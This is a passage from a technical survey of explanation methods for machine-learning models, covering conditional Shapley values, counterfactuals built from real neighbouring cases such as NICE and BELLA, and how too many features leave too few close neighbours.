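Cohort Shapley is one of several conditional Shapley methods, which estimate the model's average output given the known features. The others use a second model to fill the gaps between real rows. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) divides them into two groups. The first estimates the distribution of the unknown features given the known ones, draws values from it and runs the black-box model on the completed rows. The distribution might be a bell curve in several dimensions or come from a neural network trained to generate data. The second trains a regression to predict the black-box model's output from the known features alone. That regression learns only from real rows and their outputs, but most versions need a separate regression for each subset of features, or 1,022 regressions for ten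 features.

Olsen and Christensen reduce this computation with TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on more than 100 million synthetic tables, which takes a new table as context and makes predictions without further training. On abalone data with eight features and 3,133 training rows, its error was 3.3% lower than the previous best method's, and it took about 4 minutes instead of 12 hours, though on faster hardware. For a random forest that rated wines, TabPFN's best error was 0.129, while regressions that were themselves random forests reached 0.071, so the model that estimates the averages has to suit the model being explained. The error score measures how closely the estimated averages predict the model's actual outputs, not whether the credits would be useful to anyone.

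Mase and colleagues prefer bands because people can inspect them, whereas a generator is another black box. They make a similar objection to TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for tree-based models. TreeSHAP also averages over real rows, but it groups them by the leaves of the trees, so the model's training partly determines who counts as similar. A person who suspects unfair treatment would want to know whom the method compared them with, and an age band is easier to dispute than a union of leaves. But a cohort of two people provides only those two rows, while an estimated distribution can also use rows further away. The regression approach may still have trouble with sparse data. *Threading the Needle* proves that one version converges to the plain averages over matching rows, and recommends sampling from a smoothed distribution when the features are continuous.

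Neighbourhood SHAP, by Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021), in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, uses real rows differently. Like ordinary SHAP, it fills in the unknown features with values from other rows, but it gives more weight to rows whose values are close to the target's:

$$v(S) = \frac{\sum_i d_i\, f(x_S, x_{i,\bar S})}{\sum_i d_i}, \qquad d_i = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x_{\bar S}, x_{i,\bar S})^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

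$x_S$ holds the target's known values, $x_{i,\bar S}$ holds row $i$'s values for the remaining features, and $\sigma$ sets the width of the neighbourhood. The source rows that supply the remaining values are real, but the mixed points that go into the model usually are not. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues illustrate this with data that lie on a ring, where taking one coordinate from the target and the other from a distant row gives a point off the ring. With a small $\sigma$, the source rows are close to the target and the mixed points stay near the ring. For patient A, keeping the diastolic pressure of 112 and taking B's systolic pressure gives 160 over 112, which is possible. Taking C's gives 108 over 112, which is impossible, but C has little weight when $\sigma$ is small.

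Neighbourhood SHAP can still give some credit to a feature that the model ignores. Its weights depend on distance over the unknown features, so they change when the ignored feature becomes known. This can shift the average if that feature is correlated with ones the model uses. The credits are also narrower in scope than cohort Shapley's, because they explain how the target differs from its neighbours rather than from everyone. In data on bicycle rentals, ordinary SHAP gave a hot day's temperature a positive credit because warm days generally bring more rentals, while Neighbourhood SHAP gave it a negative credit. Among days about as hot, the correlation between temperature and rentals was slightly negative (−0.08), compared with +0.47 over all days.

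Choosing $\sigma$ is difficult in the same way as choosing the tolerance in cohort Shapley. As $\sigma$ approaches zero, all the credits shrink towards zero, and where data are sparse, a small $\sigma$ makes them vary more from sample to sample. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues suggest increasing $\sigma$ until the closest quarter of the rows holds no more than three-quarters of the weight. They also recommend plotting the credits over a range of $\sigma$ values, which doesn't require running the model again because only the weights change.

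## Using a real case as the explanation

Surrogates and cohort averages turn the neighbours into coefficients or credits. A simpler explanation shows the user the neighbours themselves. For patient A, the doctor would see patients B and E, the model's output for each, and whether each later had a stroke. This requires no fitting, and every case shown is one that can occur.

### Showing the nearest cases

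Such a list shows the doctor whether the model's predictions are consistent for similar patients and whether they have been correct. It doesn't show why the model made them. For example, B is four years younger than A and has lower blood pressure, and the model puts B's risk 0.07 lower. Comparing the two patients can't show how much of that gap comes from age.

A nearest-neighbour classifier looks up the closest training rows and copies their majority label, so those rows drive the prediction, as *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) points out. A neural network doesn't look up B when it rates A. Radulovic and colleagues concede that nobody can be sure afterwards which features produced an output, since it could have been random. They argue that if several cases with similar values get similar outputs, one can infer that those values may have contributed.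 But close neighbours also resemble the target on irrelevant features, so this inference can't separate the irrelevant features from the relevant ones.

In *Comparables XAI*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested how well people can use such cases. They borrowed the idea from property valuers, who price a house by looking at sales of similar houses and adjusting for the differences. In their main study, 330 people estimated house prices or salaries from one to four real cases, each shown with its true value and the model's prediction. One group saw only the cases. A second also got a linear regression fitted to the cases, and a third got values adjusted with slopes from LIME. The fourth got a "trace", which turns each real case into the target in small steps and records how the model's output changes along the way.

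The trace group made significantly smaller errors than the other three, which did about equally well. Two cases were better than one, but errors rose again between three and four. In a separate simulation on house prices, estimates from all four methods moved further from the model's prediction as the cases became less similar to the target. Participants estimated the true value, so the study doesn't show that they understood the model's reasons better.

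The steps of a trace are invented houses. In an example from the study's interface, moving a house 0.05 miles (about 80 metres) closer to the city centre adds $44,800 to its price. Zhang and colleagues interviewed five property professionals. One objected that these in-between houses have no market price and aren't reliable. Another, who often can't find enough comparable sales, welcomed them as extra reference points.

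The nearest cases aren't always the most useful to show. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) compared plain nearest neighbours with neighbours chosen to represent their class. When shown the representative cases, non-experts were better at spotting the model's mistakes and took 12.9 seconds per judgement instead of 15.7, but they trusted the model about as much.

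### The nearest unlike neighbour

A counterfactual shows what would change the target's prediction, which cases with the same prediction can't do. It is a changed version of the input, or another real case, that receives a different prediction. Among real cases, the natural choice is the nearest unlike neighbour, the closest case with a different prediction. If the hospital's model flags every patient whose predicted risk is above 0.40, it flags A but not B, and B is A's nearest unlike neighbour.

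Some papers define "unlike" by the recorded outcome rather than the model's prediction. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) uses the row's label, while *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) uses the prediction. With labels, the nearest unlike neighbour of A could be a patient who never had a stroke but whom the model also flags, and that patient doesn't show where the model's decision boundary is.

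Keane and Smyth (2020), in *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them*, illustrate the idea with an app that predicts whether a drinker is over the legal limit for driving. They compare two real cases that could serve as the explanation:

| | The user | Good counterfactual | Bad counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 80 kg | 80 kg | 80 kg |
| Time spent drinking | 1 hour | 1.5 hours | 3 hours |
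| Gender | Male | Male | Female |
| Meal | Empty stomach | Empty stomach | Full stomach |
| Units of alcohol | 6 | 6 | 6.5 |
| Prediction | Over | Under | Under |

The good counterfactual differs from the user only in the time, so it shows that a half-hour difference is enough to change this model's prediction. The bad one differs in four features, and the user can't tell which of them are needed. Using Patient B to explain A's prediction has the same weakness, because the two patients differ in age and in both blood pressures.

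Keane and Smyth call a counterfactual good if it differs from the target in at most two features. They base this limit on experiments in which people learned unfamiliar categories more easily when the items differed in a single feature. They acknowledge that nobody had specifically tested the limit on explanations of AI.

### How often a good one exists

To find out how many good counterfactuals real data contain, Keane and Smyth took 20 widely used data sets, paired up cases from different classes and counted the features on which each pair differed. These are five of the 20:

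| Data set | Cases | Features | Pairs with 1 or 2 differences | Pairs with 3 or 4 | Pairs with 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood alcohol | 9,291 | 7 | 1.5% | 26% | 72% |
| Iris | 150 | 4 | 0.3% | 99.8% | none possible |
| Yeast | 1,484 | 8 | 0% | 5.1% | 94.9% |
| Abalone | 4,177 | 10 | 0% | 0% | 99.9% |
| German credit | 914 | 20 | 0% | 0% | 99.9% |

Blood alcohol was the only one of the 20 in which good counterfactuals made up more than 1% of the pairs.

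The count exaggerates the shortage. It required exact matches, so blood pressures of 168 and 168.1 would count as different. It also measured the share of all pairs that were good, while a user needs only one good partner for one case. The abalone data contain 15.6 million pairs, so a share that rounds to zero could still include thousands of good pairs. When Keane and Smyth treated values within about 2% of each other as equal, just over 20% of the abalone cases had a good counterfactual. The figure was 6% for a table of 6,400 wines. Across five data sets with tolerances of 1–2%, it averaged about 11%, so about nine cases in ten still had no good counterfactual.

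One remedy for sparse data is to reuse the few good pairs of a case and its counterfactual that exist. Suppose the target is a drinker with no good counterfactual. The most similar drinker who has a good counterfactual differs from that counterfactual only in the time spent drinking. The method copies the counterfactual's time into the target's row and asks the model for a prediction. If the class doesn't change, the method tries the times of other cases in the desired class. Copying from the nearest pair raised the share of cases with a good counterfactual from 11% to about 40%, and trying further cases raised it to almost 94%. *A Few Good Counterfactuals* (Smyth and Keane, 2021) extended the method to draw on many pairs instead of one, and the extended version worked for more than 80% of targets in each of ten data sets.

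These new counterfactuals are no longer real cases. Smyth and Keane call them "endogenous" because every value comes from some real row, whereas other methods may suggest a house with 2.32 bedrooms. Real values can still form an impossible combination, such as one person's waist measurement with another's hip measurement, so Smyth and Keane go too far when they consider tests for unrealistic inputs irrelevant to endogenous counterfactuals.

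### NICE: copying values from one real neighbour

Brughmans, Leyman and Martens (2022), in *NICE* (Nearest Instance Counterfactual Explanations), also combine real values, but take them all from a single row. NICE finds the nearest unlike neighbour by Gower's distance. The model must have classified this neighbour correctly, so a borrower it approved who then defaulted wouldn't qualify. NICE then copies the neighbour's values into the target one feature at a time until the prediction changes.

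In an invented example, a loan model scores applicants from −1 to 1 and approves anyone who scores above 0. The applicant is 24 years old, and the nearest unlike neighbour is 44.

| | Age | Years in work | Income (thousands) | Loan (thousands) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | 24 | 2 | 38 | 20 | −0.40 |
| Nearest unlike neighbour | 44 | 21 | 42 | 15 | 0.31 |
| Round 1: copy age | **44** | 2 | 38 | 20 | −0.30 |
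| Round 1: copy years in work | 24 | **21** | 38 | 20 | −0.05 |
| Round 1: copy income | 24 | 2 | **42** | 20 | −0.32 |
| Round 1: copy loan | 24 | 2 | 38 | **15** | −0.22 |
| Round 2: copy loan as well | 24 | **21** | 38 | **15** | 0.13 |

In the first round, copying the years in work helps most, but the score is still below 0. NICE keeps that change and tries the other three features. Copying the loan amount now gives the highest score and the model approves the loan, so NICE stops. The explanation is that the applicant would have got the loan with 21 years in work and a loan of 15,000.

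NICE always finds an answer if the data contain at least one suitable neighbour. If no mixture changes the prediction, it copies every feature and returns the neighbour itself, which has the other prediction by definition. But every earlier point is a mixture and may be off-manifold. In the example, a 24-year-old with 21 years in work would have started working at three. The model's approval of this person is extrapolation, which using real rows was supposed to avoid.

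Brughmans and colleagues offer three rules for choosing which feature to copy next. With $x_0$ as the target, $x_p$ as the mixture kept from the previous round, $x$ as the new candidate and $\hat y$ as the target's predicted class ($+1$ or $-1$), the rules maximise

$$R_{\text{sparse}} = \hat y\,\bigl(f(x_p) - f(x)\bigr), \qquad R_{\text{close}} = \frac{R_{\text{sparse}}}{d(x_0,x) - d(x_0,x_p)}, \qquad R_{\text{plausible}} = R_{\text{sparse}}\,\bigl(e(x_p) - e(x)\bigr).$$

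The first rule, used in the example, takes the biggest step towards the other class and so tends to change few features. The second divides that step by the distance it adds. The third uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a row and then rebuilds it. Its rebuilding error $e$ tends to be larger for rows unlike those it was trained on, so the rule favours steps that make the mixture look more like real data.

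An autoencoder trained on real applicants would probably rebuild the 24-year-old with 21 years in work badly. The third rule would then copy age, income and loan first, but that would only bring the score to −0.04. It would have to copy the years in work as well, which would give the real 44-year-old. This answer is realistic, but it differs from the applicant in all four features.

The third rule does not guarantee a realistic row. Brughmans and colleagues acknowledge that a mixture will most likely have a higher reconstruction error than either of the real rows it comes from. The published formula also multiplies two terms, so a step that both moves the score the wrong way and makes the row less realistic gets a positive reward.

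### The cost of staying with the real case

Brughmans and colleagues compared ten algorithms on 40 data sets, with 200 targets per data set and two models, a neural network and a random forest. One of the ten used the nearest unlike neighbour itself, with nothing copied. The first four columns below give average ranks for the neural network, where 1 is best and 10 is worst. The last column gives the share of the neural network's counterfactuals that also changed the random forest's prediction.

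| | Few changes | Close to target | Low reconstruction error | Close to five nearest real rows | Works on the other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest unlike neighbour | 5.17 | 5.10 | 3.10 | 1.92 | 94% |
| NICE, few changes | 1.42 | 1.86 | 4.07 | 3.86 | 68% |
| NICE, close | 1.67 | 1.72 | 4.15 | 3.92 | 69% |
| NICE, plausible | 3.33 | 3.48 | 3.27 | 2.76 | 81% |
| Keane and Smyth's method | 4.39 | 5.34 | 6.66 | 6.45 | 43% |

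The plausible version of NICE optimises reconstruction error and nearly matches the real neighbour on it. The real neighbour is clearly better on distance to the nearest real rows, which this version doesn't optimise.

In Brughmans and colleagues' tests, Keane and Smyth's method found a counterfactual for 63% of targets with the neural network and 48% with the random forest, far below the 94% in Keane and Smyth's own experiment. Brughmans and colleagues had to write their own version of the method because no code was public. They also ranked a method last whenever it found no counterfactual, which accounts for some of the poor ranks of Keane and Smyth's method.

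The last column matters to a rejected applicant who follows the advice and reapplies after the bank has retrained its model. The 94% is probably inflated. A random forest partly memorises its training rows, and NICE only accepts a neighbour whose recorded label is the other class, so the forest will nearly always predict that class for it. Testing the random forest's counterfactuals on the neural network is fairer. In that test, the real neighbour worked 81% of the time, the plausible version 70% and the version with few changes 64%.

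A second benchmark shows the same trade-off. Dandl, Hofheinz and colleagues (2023) used the R package *counterfactuals* to compare nearest unlike neighbours with NICE and a genetic search on six data sets and five kinds of model. The real neighbours changed the most features and were farthest from the target, but were close to the training data.

Real cases don't score highest on every measure of plausibility. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) tested eight algorithms on 140 data sets, and its own generator, DANCE, scored best on plausibility overall. LUX, which only selects existing rows, beat it occasionally. Real cases can score lower because many measures give typical rows higher scores. *CEL* (2026), a library and benchmark for counterfactuals, measures plausibility by a row's likelihood under a density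 model, so an unusual real patient can score lower than an invented average one.

### BELLA: looking for a wanted value

When a model predicts a number, there is no other class to look for. BELLA, which enlarges its neighbourhood until a linear surrogate fits best, asks the user for a wanted value instead. In the phone company's data, an analyst might ask why the model valued a customer at 551 dollars and not 1,000. BELLA collects all real customers whose value is within 5% of 1,000 and fits a surrogate around each. For each candidate $x'$, it copies the values of the features in that surrogate into the target, which gives a modified target $\hat x$. It returns the $\hat x$ that minimises

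$$d(x, x') + \frac{d(x, \hat x)}{m},$$

where $m$ is the number of features changed.

Dividing by $m$ favours small changes to many features, the opposite of Keane and Smyth's rule. A total change of 1.2 gets a penalty of 0.2 if it is spread over six features and 0.6 if it is spread over two. Radulovic and colleagues prefer many small changes because a large change to one or two features may be impossible, for example if one of them is age.

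If no customer is within 5% of the wanted value, BELLA has to widen the search and accept more distant cases. Radulovic and colleagues describe this as a drawback of producing only real examples. But the returned $\hat x$ is not itself a real example. As in NICE, it combines the target's values with those of a real candidate, and the model's output for it may miss the wanted value. To remedy this, they relax the lasso so that BELLA copies more features.

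They tested the method by asking for values 30% of the output range above or below each prediction. With the neural network, the average normalised error was 0.14, compared with 0.05 for BELLA's ordinary explanations. On the superconductor data, the error was 57.5 kelvins. Critical temperatures there range from near 0 to 185 kelvins, so the requested change was about 55 kelvins, and leaving the material unchanged would have given about the same error.

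### Which counterfactuals people want

All these methods favour options close to the target, but people don't always choose the closest one. In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025) showed 20 crowd-workers pairs of changes that would each get a rejected loan application approved. The workers preferred the closer option in 64% of cases and the one with fewer changes in about 69%. The options came from a decision tree instead of real applicants. Choudhury and colleagues picked pairs in which the closer option was harder to achieve, according to their own estimate of how hard each feature is to change, so the 64% may not apply to ordinary pairs.

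The workers disagreed about what is hard to change. One would rather move from a private employer to a government job than borrow less. After a second study with 41 people, Choudhury and colleagues proposed a model in which each person first rejects any option that changes a feature beyond their personal limit, then picks the remaining option that is easiest for them. It predicted people's choices 84% of the time. A standard distance measure doesn't account for these personal limits and preferences, so the nearest unlike neighbour may differ from an applicant in a feature the applicant can't change. Showing several unlike neighbours gives the applicant a better chance of finding a usable one.

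*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) gives another reason to show more than one real case. It compared no explanation, feature importance scores, single counterfactuals and counterfactuals that give a range of values. Compared with no explanation, only the ranges significantly improved people's understanding of the model and the trust they showed in it. Several real cases could suggest a range where one cannot, but only if the data contain enough cases close to the target.

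## Why realistic data leave too few neighbours

Explanations from real rows get worse when few rows lie near the target. MAPLE lost its lead over LIME on tables with 70 or more features, SLISE's coefficients became unstable when it had few rows per feature, and most of the cases Keane and Smyth examined had no good counterfactual. Those tests used ordinary tables, mostly with hundreds or thousands of rows. The shortage of neighbours comes largely from the number of features, because each extra feature gives two rows another way to differ.

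### How wide a neighbourhood has to be

In the earlier example with five features, a box around the target had to span 63% of every range to hold a tenth of the rows. In general, if $n$ rows are spread evenly over $d$ features that run from 0 to 1, a cube with side $s$ holds $n s^d$ of them on average. For it to hold $k$ rows, the side has to be

$$s = \left(\frac{k}{n}\right)^{1/d}.$$

The table shows the side length for 50 neighbours out of 10,000 rows, and the number of rows needed to reduce it to 0.1.

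| Features | Side of the cube | Rows needed for a side of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.07 | 5,000 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 5 million |
| 10 | 0.59 | 5 × 10¹¹ |
| 50 | 0.90 | 5 × 10⁵¹ |

With ten features, the 50 "neighbours" come from a cube that spans 59% of every feature's range. If ages in the hospital's data span 80 years, the cube covers 47 of them, so patient A, who is 62, would have neighbours aged from about 38 to 86. Collecting more data shrinks the cube very slowly. Doubling the number of rows shortens its side by only 7%, and halving the side takes 1,024 times as many rows.

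A cube this wide also rarely fits inside the data. It fits only if the target is at least 0.29 from both ends of all ten features, which is true of about one target in 7,000. For the others, part of the cube is empty, so it has to be even wider to hold 50 rows, and the neighbours lie mostly to one side of the target.

Real features are unevenly spread and depend on one another, and this dependence can make neighbours much closer than these figures suggest. But the calculation for categorical features gives equally discouraging results.

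### Counting the loss in bits

Twenty yes-or-no features have 1,048,576 possible combinations, so a dataset of 10,000 patients can include fewer than 1% of them. If all combinations were equally common, 99% of patients would have no exact match.

Most yes-or-no features have one value that is much more common than the other, so typical patients have exact matches but unusual ones often have none. Suppose each of the 20 features has a common value that 90% of patients share, and that the features are independent. A patient with two rare values, the average number, matches about 15 of the 10,000 patients. A patient with four rare values matches 0.2 patients on average, so usually none, and 13% of patients have four or more rare values.

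Seiler, Mase and Owen (2022), in *What makes you unique?*, offer a convenient way to measure this loss. They take the cohorts of cohort Shapley, with "similar" meaning equal, and replace the average prediction with a measure of the cohort's size:

$$\text{val}(u) = -\log_2 \frac{N_t(u)}{n},$$

where $N_t(u)$ is the number of rows that match target $t$ on every feature in $u$. One unit, or bit, halves the cohort. The Shapley formula then divides the total among the features.

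Seiler and colleagues applied the measure to five features of the 7.5 million registered voters of North Carolina. On average, zip code provides 8.58 bits, age 5.39, party 1.48, race 1.22 and gender 1.17, for a total of 17.84. Singling out one person in a table of 7.5 million rows takes 22.85 bits. About five bits remain, so a typical voter belongs to a group of about 32 people (2⁵) who match on all five features. The next table shows the same subtraction for other averages they report.

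| Matching on all five features | Bits used | Voters left, including the target |
|---|---|---|
| All voters | 17.84 | 32 |
| All voters, with county instead of zip code | 14.94 | 240 |
| All voters, with ten-year age bands | 14.94 | 240 |
| White voters | 17.47 | 42 |
| Asian voters | 20.54 | 5 |
| Libertarians | 21.64 | 2 |

Machine-learning datasets usually have many more than five features and far fewer than 7.5 million rows. In a random sample of 10,000 voters, a typical voter would match nobody else, because singling out one voter in 10,000 takes only 13.3 bits of information.

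In any table, matching can use at most $\log_2(n/k)$ bits if $k$ of the $n$ rows are to remain as neighbours. To keep 50 rows out of 10,000, the limit is 7.6 bits, and matching on zip code alone would use more than that. The same limit applies to the cube. If ten features share 7.6 bits equally, each gets 0.76 bits, which narrows its range to 59% of the original.

The number of columns matters less than how many more patients each one rules out. If a table records weight in both kilograms and pounds, matching on the second column rules out nobody else. Matching on a patient number rules out everyone except the target, and matching on an exact admission time or a full address does nearly the same.

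### Errors from curvature

Distant neighbours are a problem for a linear surrogate because the black-box model is usually curved. *k-NN Regression Adapts to Local Intrinsic Dimension* (Kpotufe, 2011) bounds the error of a prediction that averages the nearest neighbours' outcomes. One part of the bound comes from noise in the outcomes and shrinks as the number of neighbours grows. The other comes from the distance to the neighbours. A surrogate's labels are the model's own outputs, which usually contain no noise because most models give the same patient the same risk every time. The remaining error comes from distance, and averaging over more neighbours does not remove it.

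The simplest case is the model $f(x) = x^2$ with the target at 0, where the true slope is 0. If the two nearest rows are at $h$ and $2h$, their outputs are $h^2$ and $4h^2$, and the line through them has a slope of

$$\frac{4h^2 - h^2}{2h - h} = 3h.$$

Neighbours at 0.01 and 0.02 give a slope of 0.03, which is a small error, but neighbours at 0.3 and 0.6 give a slope of 0.9, from which a reader would wrongly conclude that the feature matters a lot at the target. The line fits both neighbours perfectly in each case, so measuring its fidelity on the neighbourhood doesn't reveal the error.

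In general, neighbours at $u$ and $v$ give a slope of $u + v$. Neighbours at $-h$ and $h$ would give the correct slope of 0 at any distance, because their errors cancel. The error is large when the neighbours are far away and on one side, as they usually are in a wide cube that extends beyond the data.

Patient A has high blood pressure, so most of the available neighbours have lower pressure. Suppose the part of the model's risk due to systolic pressure $P$ is $(P - 120)^2/10{,}000$. At A's pressure of 168, one more point adds 0.0096 to the risk. A surrogate fitted to neighbours with pressures of 160 and 150 has a slope of 0.0070. If the nearest neighbours have pressures of 150 and 130, the slope is 0.0040, and the surrogate makes pressure look less than half as important as it is for A.

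This slope error grows in proportion to distance, so with ten features, halving it takes 1,024 times as many rows. The sign of a coefficient can also be wrong. In an example by Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, the second of two features lowers the output whenever the first is below 0. But a local linear fit gave the second feature clearly positive credit when the first was between −0.4 and 0, presumably because the fit also used points where the first feature was above 0.

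How far an explanation's neighbours can be from the target depends on how sharply the model bends near it. Banerjee and Sarkar (2026) illustrate this in *Training Neural Networks to be Locally Adaptive* with 1,000 noisy points from a curve that oscillates rapidly near 0 and flattens out further away. They fitted a small neural network to the nearest neighbours of each query point, and no single number of neighbours suited the whole curve. With 5 neighbours the fit followed the oscillations but was rough where the curve was smooth, while with 20 it was accurate on the smooth part but missed the oscillations. The roughness came from noise added to the outcomes. A surrogate's labels have no noise, so there is less reason to fit it to 20 neighbours rather than 5.

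In the worst case, no neighbourhood width is acceptable. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) constructs data on three closely spaced concentric spheres in $d$ dimensions. The model puts the middle sphere in one class and the other two in the other. An explanation consists of a ball around the target and a linear classifier meant to imitate the model inside it. The paper proves that, for any target on the outer sphere, either the classifier disagrees with the model on at least a sixth of the data in the ball, or the ball contains at most a fraction $3^{1-d}$ of all the data. This limit is about one row in 20,000 with 10 dimensions, and about one in 1.2 billion with 20.

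Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg chose the spheres to make the problem hard, and a model that classifies patients may have a much smoother boundary. But their result holds for every method that pairs a ball with a linear classifier, even one with unlimited access to the model, so a better algorithm for choosing neighbours would not solve the problem.

### Directions in which the neighbours do not vary

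A narrower neighbourhood reduces the error from curvature, but it can leave too little variation in a feature for the surrogate to estimate its effect, as in the two-line picture. If all of A's neighbours are non-smokers like A, the fit can't be used to estimate how smoking affects the prediction.

A subtler version of the problem arises when features vary, but only together. In the earlier example of two features that always agree, any weights with $w_1 + w_2 = 1$ fit the real rows perfectly, even 20 and −19. The weights the surrogate chooses therefore depend on the regulariser, the penalty on large coefficients that most surrogates include in their loss.

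Ridge regression penalises $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, which is smallest when both weights are ½. The lasso penalises $|w_1| + |w_2|$, which equals 1 for every split without a negative weight, so the outcome can depend on a detail such as the order of the columns. The split also depends on units. If $x_2$ records the same quantity in units a tenth the size, its values are ten times as large and the condition becomes $w_1 + 10w_2 = 1$. The lasso then gives all the credit to $x_2$, because a weight of 0.1 on $x_2$ has the same effect as a weight of 1 on $x_1$. Ridge gives $x_2$ 99% of it. Standardising the features removes the effect of units, but the lasso penalty is then again the same for every split without a negative weight. None of these splits depends on which feature the model uses.

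Exact copies are easy to find and delete, but near-copies can do more damage. Take a model $f = x_1^2$ that ignores $x_2$, and three rows, $(0, 0)$, $(1, 1)$ and $(2, 2.1)$, with outputs 0, 1 and 4. Exactly one linear surrogate fits all three:

$$g = -19x_1 + 20x_2.$$

The ignored feature has the largest coefficient. A straight line in $x_1$ cannot follow the curve, and the third row is otherwise distinguished only by its $x_2$ being 0.1 higher than its $x_1$, so the fit uses this difference to make up for the curvature. A regulariser would shrink the two coefficients and make the explanation look more sensible, but the penalty would still determine how credit is divided between them.

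With too few neighbours, many different sets of coefficients fit equally well, even when no features are related. A surrogate with 103 features has 104 coefficients to determine, counting the intercept. Fifty neighbours provide only 50 equations, which leaves at least 54 independent ways to change the coefficients without changing the fit. Selecting a few features first, as LIME and BELLA do, reduces the number of coefficients, but the neighbours don't contain enough information to distinguish between some of the candidate features.

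Widening the neighbourhood until it includes some smokers, or some patients whose two pressures don't move together, can make it possible to estimate these coefficients, but it also brings in more distant patients and more curvature. Some width may keep the errors from curvature and from too little variation small if data are plentiful, but a neighbourhood in sparse data can be too wide for the model's curvature and still contain too little variation.

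### Unusual targets

The shortage of neighbours is uneven, which an average over the whole table doesn't show. In the voter data, Asian voters have far fewer matches than White voters because matching on race alone uses 5.44 bits for Asian voters and 0.53 for White voters.

People often want explanations for the cases that have few neighbours. Seiler and colleagues also studied 1,066 regions on the surface of the sun, described by nine categorical features. Five of these regions produced a severe flare within a day. A typical region uses 6.81 of the 10.06 available bits and so has eight or nine matches besides itself. The five regions with severe flares use 8.85 bits on average, which leaves each of them with about one match. One feature, the region's area, uses an average of 0.07 bits across all regions, since nearly all share the same value, but 1.36 bits across those five.

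Rare classes, such as strokes in patient records or frost in weather records, have the same problem. If 1% of 10,000 patients have a stroke, a method that needs 50 neighbours from that class has only 100 rows to choose from. With ten evenly spread features, a cube that holds half of those rows spans 93% of each feature's range.

When rows are evenly spread across many features, most of them are near an edge. With one feature, 10% of rows lie within 5% of either end. With ten features, 65% of rows are that close to an end on at least one of them, and with 50 features, 99.5% are. Banerjee and Sarkar list bias near the edges of the data among the standard weaknesses of local methods. This bias is the one-sided error in the $x^2$ example.

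Kpotufe's bound depends on the query point. It includes the share of the data that falls in a ball around that point, and it is lowest where a small ball holds a large share. The same table can therefore support a good explanation for one patient and a poor one for the next.

### When all distances look alike

Having many features also makes it harder to say which rows are the neighbours. For two random points in the cube whose features run from 0 to 1, the squared difference on each feature averages 1/6, so the distance between them is about $\sqrt{d/6}$, which is 1.3 for 10 features, 4.1 for 100 and 12.9 for 1,000. The standard deviation of the distance stays at about 0.24, so it falls from 19% of the typical distance to 6% and then 2%. *Choosing ℓp norms in high-dimensional spaces based on hub analysis* uses this ratio of standard deviation to mean as the usual measure of distance concentration,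 the tendency of all points to end up almost equally far apart.

With 10,000 evenly spread rows, the nearest one is about a hundredth as far away as a typical row when there are two features, about a third as far with ten, and about three-quarters as far with 100. *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (2021) quotes a definition under which a nearest-neighbour query is unstable, for a chosen $\varepsilon$, if most points are less than $1 + \varepsilon$ times as far away as the nearest one. With 100 features, the query is unstable at $\varepsilon = 0.5$. A small measurement error or a change in how one column is scaled can then replace many of the neighbours.

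LIME's distance weights have the same problem, because LIME applies them before it reduces the number of features. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) points out that with many features the weights no longer separate near inputs from distant ones. The explanation stops being local, and many features get similar, low importance.

Concentration also goes together with hubs, rows that appear in the neighbour lists of many other rows. *Choosing ℓp norms in high-dimensional spaces based on hub analysis* attributes hubs to points near the centre of the data, which are closer than average to the other points. In the hospital, the same few typical patients would repeatedly be listed as "similar cases" for people who have little in common.

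One proposed remedy is to change $p$ in the distance formula $\left(\sum_j |x_j - z_j|^p\right)^{1/p}$, where $p = 2$ gives the Euclidean distance and $p = 1$ the sum of absolute differences. Values of $p$ below 1 keep distances further apart, but *When fractional quasi p-norms concentrate* (2025) notes that they improved results in only some earlier experiments. Mirkes, Allohibi and Gorban (2020), in *Fractional Norms and Quasinorms Do Not Help to Overcome the Curse of Dimensionality*, tested eight values of $p$ on 37 classification problems. Smaller values gave more contrast between near and far points, but the advantage shrank as the number of dimensions grew. Nearest-neighbour classifiers using $p = 0.01$, which gave the most contrast, were among the least accurate. In tests comparing all eight values together, 0.5, 1 and 2 performed about equally well, although 2 often did slightly worse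 in pairwise comparisons.

Contrast is therefore a poor guide to whether neighbours are useful, and the same finding weakens the case against neighbours in high dimensions. *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* points out that nearest-neighbour classifiers stay reasonably accurate in high dimensions, whereas they would guess at random if concentration made neighbours meaningless. *The Curse Revisited* (2021) separates signal from noise in the data and finds that neighbours can remain the right ones even when noise makes up most of the distance. *On the Difficulty of Nearest Neighbor Search* (2012) adds that contrast improves in larger databases and in data where most entries are zero, such as word counts.

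These are good reasons not to treat concentration as decisive, but they concern only whether the rows are ranked correctly. A surrogate also needs the neighbours to be close. The slope of $3h$ depends on their distance, so it is wrong even if the rows at $h$ and $2h$ really are the closest in the table. A classifier, by contrast, can give the right class from fairly distant neighbours, as long as they are on the same side of the boundary.

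### How far low intrinsic dimension helps

*Foundations of Vector Retrieval* (2024) argues that the data manifold has far fewer dimensions than the table has columns, which is the best reply to the cube calculation. *scikit-dimension* (Bac, Mirkes and colleagues, 2021) describes the intrinsic dimension of a data set as the smallest number of parameters that can represent it accurately enough. A hundred blood measurements that all follow from the state of three organs would have an intrinsic dimension of about three.

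Kpotufe uses a definition that relates directly to neighbours. Shrink a ball around the target to half its radius, and see how much of the data it loses. If about a quarter of the rows remain, the data are two-dimensional there, and if about an eighth remain, they are three-dimensional, however many columns the table has. Kpotufe proves that the error of nearest-neighbour regression depends on this local dimension and not on the number of features. Banerjee and Sarkar state the consequence for distances, which is that the radius of a neighbourhood shrinks like

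$$\left(\frac{k}{n}\right)^{1/d^*},$$

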